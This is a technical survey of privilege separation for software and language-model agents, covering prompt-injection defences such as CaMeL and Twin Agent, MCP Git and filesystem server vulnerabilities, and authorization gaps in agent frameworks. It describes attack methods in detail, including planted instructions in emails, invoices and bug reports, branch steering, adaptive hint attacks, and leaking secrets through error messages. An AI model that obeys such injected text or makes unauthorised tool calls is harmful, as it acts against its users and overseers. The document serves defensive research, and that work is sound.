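Chien and colleagues describe a similar case in the Linux kernel, where a tracing function clears a block of memory at whatever address its caller gives. A hostile driver could give the address of the record that stores a process's user number. Clearing the record sets that number to zero, which is the superuser's. Their source-code analysis can find this path without needing a crash. But it covers only memory operations, so it would not detect a browser returning one site's cookies to another.

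### Who secures the interface

In their 2024 survey of compartmentalization, Lefeuvre and colleagues found that most research systems did not handle interface safety themselves. Tools for enforcing boundaries often relied on the chosen boundary already being safe, or on developers to secure each component. Of 27 methods for deciding where to divide a program, only 8 also tried to automate interface safety, and Privtrans was not one of them.

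The survey calls it a misconception that interface safety is a separate problem from enforcing the boundary. The software that enforces a boundary often has information that other code lacks, such as which memory belongs to which compartment. Without that information, it may be impossible to check whether a pointer is legitimate.

Research had also moved towards shared memory and calls that look like ordinary function calls, because these fit existing programs more easily. Most of the 61 deployed systems in the survey passed messages instead, which makes it easier to copy and check data. Their developers had paid close attention to interfaces but had chosen nearly all the boundaries by hand. The only partial exception was Firefox's library isolation, which uses RLBox.

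RLBox uses C++ types to track data from an untrusted library. It adds some checks automatically and stops the program from compiling where a developer still needs to write one, but Narayan and colleagues assume that the checks developers write are correct. When ConfFuzz tested a Markdown library that Narayan and colleagues had also isolated, it found every interface fault they had addressed, and one more that came from a difference in library versions.

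### Automated repair

In March 2026, Hu and colleagues reported early work on using language models to write the missing checks. Their framework takes the program's source code, a list of the functions at the boundary, and a statement of which compartment is untrusted. When ConfFuzz finds a fault, the framework gives the model a crash report and tells it which compartment is untrusted.

The framework also guides where the model puts the patch. It classifies the corrupted data as a pointer, a single value, a structure or an opaque handle, then examines the chain of function calls that led to the crash. The model should patch the trusted function that first uses the corrupted data. If that function belongs to a library whose source code is unavailable, the model should patch the last function that passes the data to it.

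To test a patch, ConfFuzz restores a snapshot of the program from just before the attack and repeats the attack. It then tries variations, because a patch may fix only part of the problem. For example, a check might reject negative list positions but accept positions past the end of the list. If the patch fails, the model receives the result and tries again. After a set number of attempts, the framework writes a report for a human developer.

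Hu and colleagues tested the framework on one fault in Apache, where a compromised Markdown module corrupts a pointer that Apache later uses. The framework put the patch in the intended function in all ten runs. Two older OpenAI models were given the fault without the extra information. GPT-4o-mini put the patch in the intended function in 10% of runs, and GPT-5 did so in 20%. In half its runs, GPT-5 put the check inside the untrusted module, where an attacker could remove it.

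The 100% figure measures where the patches were placed, not whether they worked. The framework's rules also gave priority to the intended function, and the comparison models did not receive those rules. Still, the result suggests that a model needs information about which side is hostile, since a check on the wrong side offers no protection however well it is written.

The patches were incomplete. The one GPT-5 produced alone checked only for a null pointer. The framework's patch also rejected pointers to unusable memory, but it relied on a checking function that the researchers assumed to exist. Neither patch would detect a pointer to usable memory that held corrupted data. The framework's patch validation was still unfinished. Because the framework starts from a crash, it also would not find a well-formed request that the program should refuse.

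Hu and colleagues plan to test the framework on the full ConfFuzz collection. They have not yet worked out what a program should do after a check fails. If Apache stopped whenever a module supplied a bad value, a compromised module could take the website offline.

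## Splitting a language-model agent into planner and executor

In a language-model agent, the planner is the model, which holds no credentials and cannot act by itself. In the usual arrangement, which Willison (2023) describes in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, developers tell the model to write its requests in a fixed format. Ordinary code finds each request in the model's output, runs the requested action and adds the result to the model's next prompt. That code is the executor, and its list of tools serves the same purpose as the table of permitted requests in OpenSSH's monitor.

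The planner then corresponds to the unprivileged process. It reads emails, web pages and files that strangers may have written, and anyone who controls it can request anything on the list. OpenSSH's developers could keep their list short, but according to *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026), agents usually get more access than any one task needs because the tools they need depend on what the user asks.

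### Instructions hidden in data

An attacker usually takes over a process by exploiting a bug, but may be able to take over a planner just by writing a sentence that it will read. In prompt injection, a model follows text in its data as if it were an instruction. For example, a stranger's email might tell the user's assistant to delete all the user's messages. If the user asks for a summary of the email, the planner reads it and may then request the deletion as if the user had asked for that too.

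In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so it has no built-in boundary between them. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to plan for an attacker who can use the tools directly. Because the executor holds the credentials, the attacker would act with the executor's authority.

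Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tell developers to assume that an attacker who can control any input to a model can control all of its output. Under this rule, a developer cannot use a model to clean up untrusted data. For example, a model's summary of a hostile email is as untrustworthy as the email. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, since models often ignore injected instructions. Provos and colleagues were equally pessimistic about the unprivileged process.

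### Shortening the tool list

Alhindi tested how much a shorter list helps, using seL4, a small operating system kernel that lets a program act only through capabilities. The agent ran in isolation with a separate channel for each function it could call, and the kernel refused every other call. The kernel also identified the calling agent to each tool, information that ssh-agent has to get from the client.

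The tasks came from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that gives an agent jobs in a simulated workplace or bank and plants an attacker's instructions in the data its tools return. Alhindi ran 249 combinations of task and attack three times each. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every function, and 7% of the time when it could call only the functions in the benchmark's own solution to the task. The planner, an older model, GPT-4o-mini, tried 2,095 calls to functions it did not have access to. Every successful attack used functions that the task required, and about half used send_money, which the agent needed to pay a bill.

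Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker's goal required, much as an attacker in control of a process would. Even with the short lists, the script succeeded in 67 cases (27%). The fooled model had done less damage because it did not always carry out the whole attack. The script's result measures the interface better, since it doesn't depend on how easily one model is fooled. Both figures are a best case for short lists, because developers who must choose the tools before they know the task would probably allow more tools.

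An executor can also change the list of allowed tools as the agent works. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that follow a fixed plan. It proves that injected instructions cause no additional leaks if, before the agent first reads untrusted text, the executor permanently withdraws every tool those instructions could call. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injected instruction produces a single call. Withdrawing tools this way resembles OpenSSH's stages, but it rules out common tasks such as reading an email and then replying to it.

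### Moving the planner to the trusted side

Willison's 2023 proposal makes a second split, between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and plans the work, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, acts as the executor and passes data between the two models.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model receives only the name and requests a summary of $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display $VAR2 to the user, without having read the email or the summary.

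In this design the planner is the trusted side, which reverses the first mapping. The quarantined model corresponds to the unprivileged process, and its interface is very narrow because it can only return a value. Willison lets the planner see that value only if the controller can verify that it is harmless, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports a test of a similar split on 649 attacks that had all worked against a single agent. Separating the agent that read untrusted text from the agent with the tools reduced the success rate to 0.31%. Keeping one agent but putting the data into a structured format reduced it only to 14.18%. Because the attacks were selected for beating the undefended agent, the test is weak evidence of how well the split would resist an attacker who knows the new design.

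### One request in CaMeL

Willison's design protects the choice of actions but not the values those actions use. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address. Instructions hidden in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The planner would still request the right action, but the executor would send the document to the wrong person.

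Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, designed CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The planner sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder there.
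2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the contents come from an untrusted source.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only text in the form of an email address, so the model cannot return a paragraph of instructions, but it can return the wrong address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email and is therefore untrusted too.
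5. Before running send_email, the interpreter checks the rule for that tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user to approve it.

Text in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing it before any model read the email. CaMeL takes its name from "capabilities", but its capabilities are tags that record where a value came from and who may read it, whereas Hardy's grant access to a resource. The tags supply the kind of information that was missing at Tymshare.

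### CaMeL's results

Singh and Srinivasa (2026) write in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* that CaMeL's designers reported it completing 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other researchers have since measured much larger drops in task completion. In *SecureClaw*'s (2026) comparison, an adapted version of CaMeL withstood all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured completion rates of 30.9% for CaMeL and 61.9% for an undefended agent, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had reduced the number of times CaMeL could retry a failed program, which they say lowered its rate by about four percentage points.

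Some of the loss comes from the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times with its policy checks on and three times with them off. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without the checks and 18 with them. With a second model, the number fell from 34 to 18.

The planner also has to write code for results it has never seen. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on tasks that an agent divides among several specialised agents. Success still fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, though by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had already added descriptions of each tool's return format, which the planner needed to write code that could read the results.

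An agent that stops early also resists attacks. *MetaPermit* (2026) examines 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL stayed secure but was not useful. In 4,706 of them, it made at most two tool calls before stopping. Dongol notes that an executor that refused every call could be proved secure under his definition, so researchers have to measure completed tasks separately.

Garby and colleagues separate what the fixed plan achieves from what the checks achieve. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needs an action that would not normally appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning before reading usually defeats the attack. In the other 47, the plan already contains the actions the attacker needs, so protection depends on the checks.

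AgentDojo's standard attacks have also become too easy for newer models to resist. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) found that four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks even with policies switched off. Zero successful attacks on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a design. Zhou and colleagues' own system rejects a model's program unless the program satisfies policies written as programming-language types. To test it, they forced any model that read an injected instruction to obey it. Up to 42% of attacks then succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. With policies on, the system completed about twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL.

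### Permitted tools, attacker's values

Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. In Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, the planner can approve certain uses of untrusted data before reading any of it. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A check on the data's origin could stop this only by refusing every payment based on a file. The CaMeL paper places the same case outside its threat model.

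An executor that checks only one argument of a request can also miss an attack in another. Singh and Srinivasa studied a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. An injected instruction told it to send a secret to the same service, and the executor delivered the secret because it checked only the destination. The researchers then blocked uploads that contained a complete line from a sensitive file, but two attacks got through by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. Requiring the exact expected text stopped the attacks they tried, but also rejected reports with harmless formatting differences. A version that ignored those differences accepted the reports and still blocked the attacks, though they tested it in only four runs.

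User approval has the same problem of scope. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and that approval lets the next message through regardless of its content. An injected instruction can use the approval first to send private data, and the executor then refuses the user's own reply. If the approval covers the exact text, the injected call can send only what the user approved. Similarly, OpenSSH's monitor keeps its own copy of the approved key during public-key login.

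A fixed plan may also contain a branch that an attacker can exploit. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen and clicking. Such an agent's plan might include a step to close a cookie notice if one appears. In an attack they call branch steering, the researchers placed a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it as planned and was taken to the attacker's website.

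### Ways back to the planner

The fixed plan protects the agent only if it doesn't let untrusted text choose which tools to call. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a task that required reading a file and following its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could turn lines of the file into calls to any tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions, even though the planner had never read it.

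Error messages are another route. If CaMeL's program fails, the planner gets a description of the error and tries again. This loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks where data came from. CaMeL censors the messages, but a failed check can still reveal one bit of a secret, and Garby and colleagues point out that repeated attempts could reveal the rest. They also found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it under a secret condition, but not when the condition makes the program skip the change, which can reveal just as much. In Randori, the planner tests and revises its program on artificial data until it works, so it needs no error messages from the real run.

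Systems with several agents can turn data back into instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues had three CaMeL agents summarise job applications from a database and send the summary to a colleague. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both kept this text away from their planners. But the coordinating agent's program pasted the summary into its message to the third agent, whose planner treated the message as a request from its user and added a step to send the email to the outside address.

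The researchers' repair splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter blocks the call if the instructions depend on anything a tool returned, and the receiving planner never sees the data. In tests on five models, with 949 attacked tasks each, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the repair. Every attack that succeeded against the separate agents used the route that the repair closed. On the earlier set of divided tasks, the repair lowered performance by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

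Passing on only a few fields is safer still. Alhindi built a team of agents that paid invoices, and sent it a genuine invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 23 of 40 runs the note reached the coordinating agent, and in 7 that agent changed the account. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the email with a small conventional program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note never reached an agent. This works for invoices because the team needs only those fields, but it would not help an agent that has to summarise a customer's complaint.

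### Twin Agent's short hints

Twin Agent, published in July 2026, deliberately lets some untrusted text through. It argues that a fixed plan suits short tasks but not long ones such as fixing software, where each step depends on what the last one revealed. Its Explore Agent reads everything but cannot take privileged actions. The Safe Agent, which takes those actions, cannot see the untrusted material. Before each action, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the benchmark. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so it only needs to send what is missing for the next step.

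Hu and colleagues rely on the observation that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts. They also use a model to screen each hint, and they remind the Safe Agent that hints are untrusted. Under Chromium's rule, neither the hint nor the screening model's verdict is trustworthy, because an attacker can influence the inputs that produce them.

| Test and model | Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
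|---|---|---:|---:|
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | Two agents, no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

The software repair test used 232 bug reports with injected instructions to add or delete a file. Without hints, the agents repaired nothing because the agent making the changes could not learn what the bug was. The overall AgentDojo figure combines a drop in completion on the Slack tasks, from 90.5% to 66.7%, with gains in the other three groups.

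These attacks were not designed for Twin Agent, so the researchers also built an attack using knowledge of its design. They used a model to search for short, persuasive hints, then planted text in the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy those hints word for word. The Explore Agent always did so in single-step tests. Over complete tasks, the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. When the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, none succeeded again, which suggests that success was partly due to chance. An attacker who can file many bug reports may therefore still succeed.

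Longer hints helped the agent complete more tasks but also made attacks easier. With shorter hint limits, the system cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent. It has no formal security guarantee, unlike designs that keep untrusted text away from the planner.

### What the designers accept

Willison called his own 2023 design "pretty bad" because it was complicated to build and made the assistant less pleasant to use. The 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* presents the loss of usefulness as a deliberate trade-off. In a passage Willison quotes, it says that its patterns "explicitly prevent [agents] from solving arbitrary tasks".

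The CaMeL paper describes prompt injection as "not fully solved". Users have to write and maintain the policies, and people asked to approve many actions may stop reading the requests. CaMeL also trusts the user's first prompt, so a user who pastes in text from a hostile web page gives it directly to the planner. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies this trust as one of three gaps.

More precise policies can recover some of the lost usefulness. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies in the same enforcement system. One, taken from an earlier design, tracks broad labels for trust and secrecy, and the other sets rules for individual actions and arguments. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the first and 62.5% under the second, while successful attacks rose only from 0.6% to 0.9%. Someone still has to write the rules for each tool. Zhou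 and colleagues suggest using strict checks as a filter, so that the user approves only the actions the checks cannot clear.

Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the performance loss to shrink as models get better at writing programs in advance. Their results mostly support this where the loss comes from planning without seeing the data. Better planning would not help when a policy forbids something the user wants, as in the banking tasks that take payment details from a file.

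### Where the parallel fails

Developers can fix the bug that let an attacker into a process. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a database runs an attacker's text as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, because the database treats them differently. A language model doesn't treat them differently, so there may never be an equivalent fix for prompt injection. A planner that reads strangers' emails is exposed to attack during normal operation, whereas a login server is compromised only if something has gone wrong.

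A forbidden request is also weaker evidence of an attack when it comes from a model, because a planner can request the wrong tool without any attacker involved. In Alhindi's experiment, some ordinary tasks failed because the model tried to use a function that the task did not need. OpenSSH and Chrome can cut off the sender after one forbidden request, but an executor that did the same would often stop tasks when there was no attack. David C still recommends logging failed calls, since attackers may need several attempts to refine an injection.

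The largest difference is how well developers can list legitimate requests beforehand. OpenSSH's developers could do so because everyone knows what a login is for. An agent's legitimate requests depend on what the user asks and sometimes on what the agent finds. Even the same action with a single tool may have different effects. Foerster and colleagues point out that a click at a given place on the screen might log the user in, delete data or open a malicious site, so a rule about clicks cannot be used to tell which are safe.

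Their planner wrote programs meant to cover the possibilities in advance. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working without the restriction. Dongol's proofs do not apply to agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, because these agents have no plan fixed before they read untrusted text, so their actions cannot be checked against one.

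## Git and file tools for language models: requests that reached too far

Many working agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released in November 2024. About a year later, Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group under the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

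### How a tool call reaches a file

MCP divides the executor into two programs. The client, such as a chat application or a code editor, runs the conversation with the model, and the server provides the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, sets out the exchange. The client requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, a description for the model, and a schema with the names and types of its arguments. A weather tool's schema, for example, might require a location as text. The model chooses a tool and fills in the arguments. The client then sends the call to the server, which carries it out and returns a result for the model to read.

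The server carries out each request with its own access. A server on the user's computer can normally open any file that the user can, and a server for an online service holds a credential for the user's account. The schema offers little protection because it can require a path to be text, but the path to a private file is also text. The specification therefore requires servers to validate every input and control access themselves.

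Anthropic also published reference servers to show other developers how to build their own. Outside researchers found that two of the servers did not keep to the limits users had set.

### The Git server

Git stores a software project's files and their earlier versions in a directory called a repository. Anthropic's mcp-server-git lets a model inspect changes, record new ones and switch between versions. In 2025, the security company Cyata reported three faults in the server.

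A user can start this server with the option --repository to specify which repository it should work on. Each tool call also names a repository in the argument repo_path. The server used repo_path without comparing it with the user's setting, so a planner could work on any repository that the server's account could open. Like the address in GetCookies, repo_path let the untrusted side choose the resource, although here the user had already specified the correct one. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) describes the repair. The server now resolves both paths, following any symbolic links (files that point to another location), and refuses the call unless the requested path is inside the permitted repository.

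Most of the tools worked only on existing repositories, but git_init created new ones in any directory the server could reach. The other tools could then work there too. According to OSV's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025), the developers removed git_init in version 2025.9.25 because they had intended the server only for existing repositories. The advisory for this fault, CVE-2025-68143, followed on 17 December, almost three months later.

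The remaining fault, CVE-2025-68144, affected git_diff, which shows the differences between versions, and git_checkout, which switches to another version. Both should receive the name of a version, but the server put whatever text it received straight into a Git command. Git reads text beginning with a hyphen as an option, and one such option sends the output to a file. A tool meant for viewing changes could therefore overwrite any file the server's account could write to. Hardy's compiler destroyed the billing records in much the same way.

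The server now rejects values that begin with a hyphen and uses Git to check that the value refers to a real version. NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), the US government's record, lists 2025.12.17 as the fixed version but was written before that version was released. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists 2025.12.18, which Cyata also recommends.

The git_add tool, which selects files for the next recorded version, did not check that they were inside the repository. A planner could select a private file from elsewhere on the computer, and a later request to publish the project's changes could expose it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) dates the advisory to 25 February 2026. The server had used a Python library that did not enforce the repository boundary. Since version 2026.1.14 it has passed the request to the Git program, which GitLab says properly rejects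 outside paths. Passing text to Git had caused the git_diff fault, so whether doing so is safe depends on how Git interprets the text.

### The filesystem server

Anthropic's filesystem server lets a model read, write and list files. The user starts it with a list of allowed directories, and the server is supposed to refuse access to anything outside them. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, explains two ways this check failed.

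In CVE-2025-53110, the server tested whether the requested path began with the text of an allowed path. If the user had allowed /home/ana/notes, the server would also accept /home/ana/notes-private, a separate directory beside it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) confirms that such matches could give access to unintended files.

CVE-2025-53109 involved symbolic links. The server resolved each link and correctly raised an error when the target lay outside the allowed directories. But the code that handled this error was written for cases where the server could not find the target because the model was creating a new file, and it checked only the directory that contained the link. If that directory was allowed, the server followed the link to the forbidden target.

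In both cases, the server acted with the permissions of the account it ran under. Beber describes a computer on which someone with few permissions could give instructions to a Claude application running for a more privileged user. By combining the faults, the less privileged person could read and change any file the other user could, and eventually run code as that user.

Beber reported both faults on 30 March 2025, and the fixed version, 2025.7.1, appeared on 1 July. Under an older numbering scheme, GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists versions before 0.6.3 as affected, while OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists those before 0.6.4. Both advise upgrading to 2025.7.1, but neither describes the new check. Beber's account shows that a sound check must compare whole directory names and treat a refusal as final.

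During the tests, the server carried out a request to work in a directory that was not on Claude's list of allowed directories. Claude then looked up the list and commented that this might be a security vulnerability.

### Removing, narrowing and checking

Removing git_init meant that the planner could no longer misuse it and the developers no longer had to check its argument. They could remove the tool with little loss because it was outside the server's purpose, whereas a filesystem server needs its file-reading tool.

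A developer can instead narrow an argument so that it can't express the harmful request, as Mozilla did when it replaced the address in Prompt:Open with a type of dialog. None of the Git server's repairs went quite this far. The closest was the repair to git_diff, which now accepts only the names of versions, but the argument is still free text that the server has to check. The developers could have dropped repo_path from the tools when a single repository is configured, though a server started without that setting would still need it.

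A server that checks an argument still accepts it, so the check has to be right for every value. The filesystem server already had a check in place for both of its faults, but one was too loose and the other was undone by its own error handling. The December fix to the Git server added a check on repo_path but left the file paths in git_add unchecked for another release. A server could avoid comparing paths as text by opening the allowed directory once and working only through that handle, as CHERIoT's developers suggested for Exchange. The operating system would also have to refuse links and relative paths that lead out of the directory.

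### When a model fills in the arguments

Programmers have long known about errors like these, in which a path leads out of a directory or a program reads text as an option. Some of them do little harm in a tool that only its owner uses. For example, someone who types a strange option into Git can overwrite only files that they could have overwritten anyway.

When a language model plans the calls, the owner of the files may not be the person choosing the arguments. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* lists a project's README and a bug description as places where an attacker could plant a prompt injection. If the model follows it, the server becomes a confused deputy, and the call does not record whose words led the model to choose the arguments.

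Anthropic did not at first treat the Git server's behaviour as a vulnerability. Cyata reported the unchecked repo_path and git_init on 24 June 2025, and the next day Anthropic marked the report "informative". Cyata then found the git_diff fault and a way to run code, and sent a second report on 6 July. Anthropic reopened the case later that month and accepted it in September. Cyata does not give Anthropic's reasons, but the sequence suggests that Anthropic took the server's failure to enforce its user's limit less seriously until Cyata showed what an attacker could do with it.

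To run code, an attacker needed the planner to have both the Git server and a tool that could write files, which the filesystem server and many code editors provide. The attacker could then turn a directory into a repository and write settings there that made Git run a command. Similarly, reading a private file only brought its contents into the model's context, and an attacker needed another tool to send them out. A reviewer who examined each server alone could miss these combinations. Cyata advises users to check which servers they run together.

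Attackers may also get several attempts. OpenSSH's monitor shuts down after an invalid request, but the Model Context Protocol specification recommends returning input errors to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again. A model can use these errors to fix a wrong date, but a model misled by an attacker can also use them to learn why its last path failed. The specification requires servers to limit the rate of calls, which slows repeated attempts.

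### Who should set the limit

Arguably, a tool server is the wrong place for these limits. Its author cannot know which files a user considers private, and may forget a check each time they add a tool. The user, the client or a sandbox around the server could instead set one boundary for all the tools.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends treating any tool call as potentially high-risk and using the operating system to deny a server any files and networks it does not need. A sandbox that let the filesystem server open only its allowed directories would have prevented both of its faults from exposing anything else. But a sandbox would not have stopped git_diff from overwriting the project's own files, because the Git server must be able to write to the repository it works on.

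Restricting access to local files also doesn't protect an online account. The NSA reports that users of a server for GitHub gave its tools blanket access to public and private repositories. Access then has to be limited by the credential or by a component between the planner and the service. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of GitHub's own workflows, which run the MCP server read-only, send changes through a separate job with its own permissions, and use a gateway to control which tools an agent can see.

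Leaving the decision to users is less convincing in these cases, because they had already named a repository or a list of directories and the servers failed to enforce that choice. Asking users to approve each call would have helped only if they noticed a leading hyphen or a few extra letters in a directory's name.

The specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, and says clients should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user the arguments before sending them. It only recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. The Model Context Protocol overview says applications must obtain consent before invoking any tool, but also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The NSA likewise concludes that security depends on how carefully developers build each server.

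The version of the Model Context Protocol released on 28 July 2026 moves more of this work to developers. It deprecates Roots, a feature that let a client tell a server which directories to work in, although Roots will keep working for at least a year. The project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) suggests replacing it with tool arguments, resource addresses or the server's configuration. A boundary set in the server's configuration is safer than one passed as a tool argument, which the planner would choose, as it chose repo_path. The planner can't change the configuration, but the boundary only holds if the server checks requests against it.

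The new version also forbids a server from changing its list of tools because of earlier requests on the same connection. A server therefore can't shorten the list as a task proceeds, the way OpenSSH's monitor limits requests by stage. The list may still depend on the caller's credentials, and a client or gateway can hide tools from the model.

### What MCP calls a confused deputy

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* has a section on confused deputies, but it covers only servers that act as a go-between for another company's service. Such a server may use one fixed identity with that service for all its clients. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may skip the approval page on later requests. An attacker can then register a client with the go-between and trick the user into following a link that gives this client access to the user's account without a new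 approval. The guidance requires the go-between to get the user's approval for each client separately.

The Git server's faults fit Hardy's definition just as well, but approval for each client would not have prevented them, because the user had approved the client whose model supplied the bad path.

The July version's advice on handles comes closer to Hardy's problem. MCP no longer keeps a session between calls, so a server that manages a shopping basket, for example, returns an identifier, or handle, which the model includes in later calls. The specification says that where callers log in, the handle is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call whether the caller may use it. If callers don't log in, anyone who has the handle can use it, so the server should make it hard to guess and let it expire. Akamai (2026), an internet security company, warned before the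 release that attackers could reach customers' data if developers failed to secure state tracked this way.

Checking the caller stops one customer from opening another's basket, but a planner following a stranger's instructions can still use a customer's basket, because its calls carry that customer's credentials no matter who gave the instructions.

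## Tool calls that say whose data to use

A hotel company's agent may need a tool that lists reservations. Permission to use the tool lets the planner request a list, but does not determine which hotels' reservations the list may contain. That depends on the records requested and the person the agent is working for. If an executor checks only permission to use the tool, anyone who can use it can read every record the tool can reach.

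### When the agent may and the user may not

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express the missing check with a permission graph. Each user, agent, tool and data store is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first may access the second. R is the set of all these arrows. When an agent accesses a target for a logged-in user, it is a confused deputy if

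(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In words, the agent may reach the target but the user who asked may not.

The paper's example is an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent has access to the human resources database because it also does administrative work, but the employee does not. R therefore contains an arrow to the database from the agent but not from the employee. The agent should use the employee's permissions instead of its own, which would make the query fail.

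The framework classes this failure as a breach of source authorization, its rule that instructions must come from authenticated sources. But the employee in this example has logged in, and nobody has forged anything or injected an instruction, so a check of that rule alone would let the query through. The executor also has to look up whether this employee may read this database.

The condition does not cover cases where a user is allowed to read a record but never asked for it. If a hidden instruction makes the planner fetch one of the user's own private files, both arrows exist, so the condition is not met.

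### What three frameworks check

Developers often build agents on a framework, a library that presents tools to the model and runs the calls it makes. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of specific versions of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. None had a default check that compares a call's actual argument values with a policy before the tool runs and refuses the call if they do not match.

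| Framework | Default checks | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists and, in common cases, the arguments have the right form | The argument values |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | The argument values |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list and the account key allows it | Values such as the amount, customer and payment |

Mellafe Zuvic calls these default checks "capability gating". "Capability" means something different here than it does for Hardy, because access to a tool brings access to every record the tool can reach.

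To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a mock merchant system with a tool for changing the account that receives the merchant's money. The model's output was fixed in advance as a call to change this account to an attacker's. LangChain's ordinary code ran the call and changed the account, and a companion test found the same gap in LlamaIndex. Because the output was fixed, the demonstration does not measure how often models make such calls. In a separate test of how often they do, 12 low-cost models attempted an unauthorised call in an average of 60.3% of trials, and 15 flagship models in an average of 18.9%.

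Mellafe Zuvic does not describe the defaults as vulnerabilities, because the frameworks leave authorisation to the application developer, who can add a policy or a human approval step. This is reasonable, since a framework's developers cannot know which account belongs to a merchant. They could still make the framework block a tool that moves money until someone supplies a policy.

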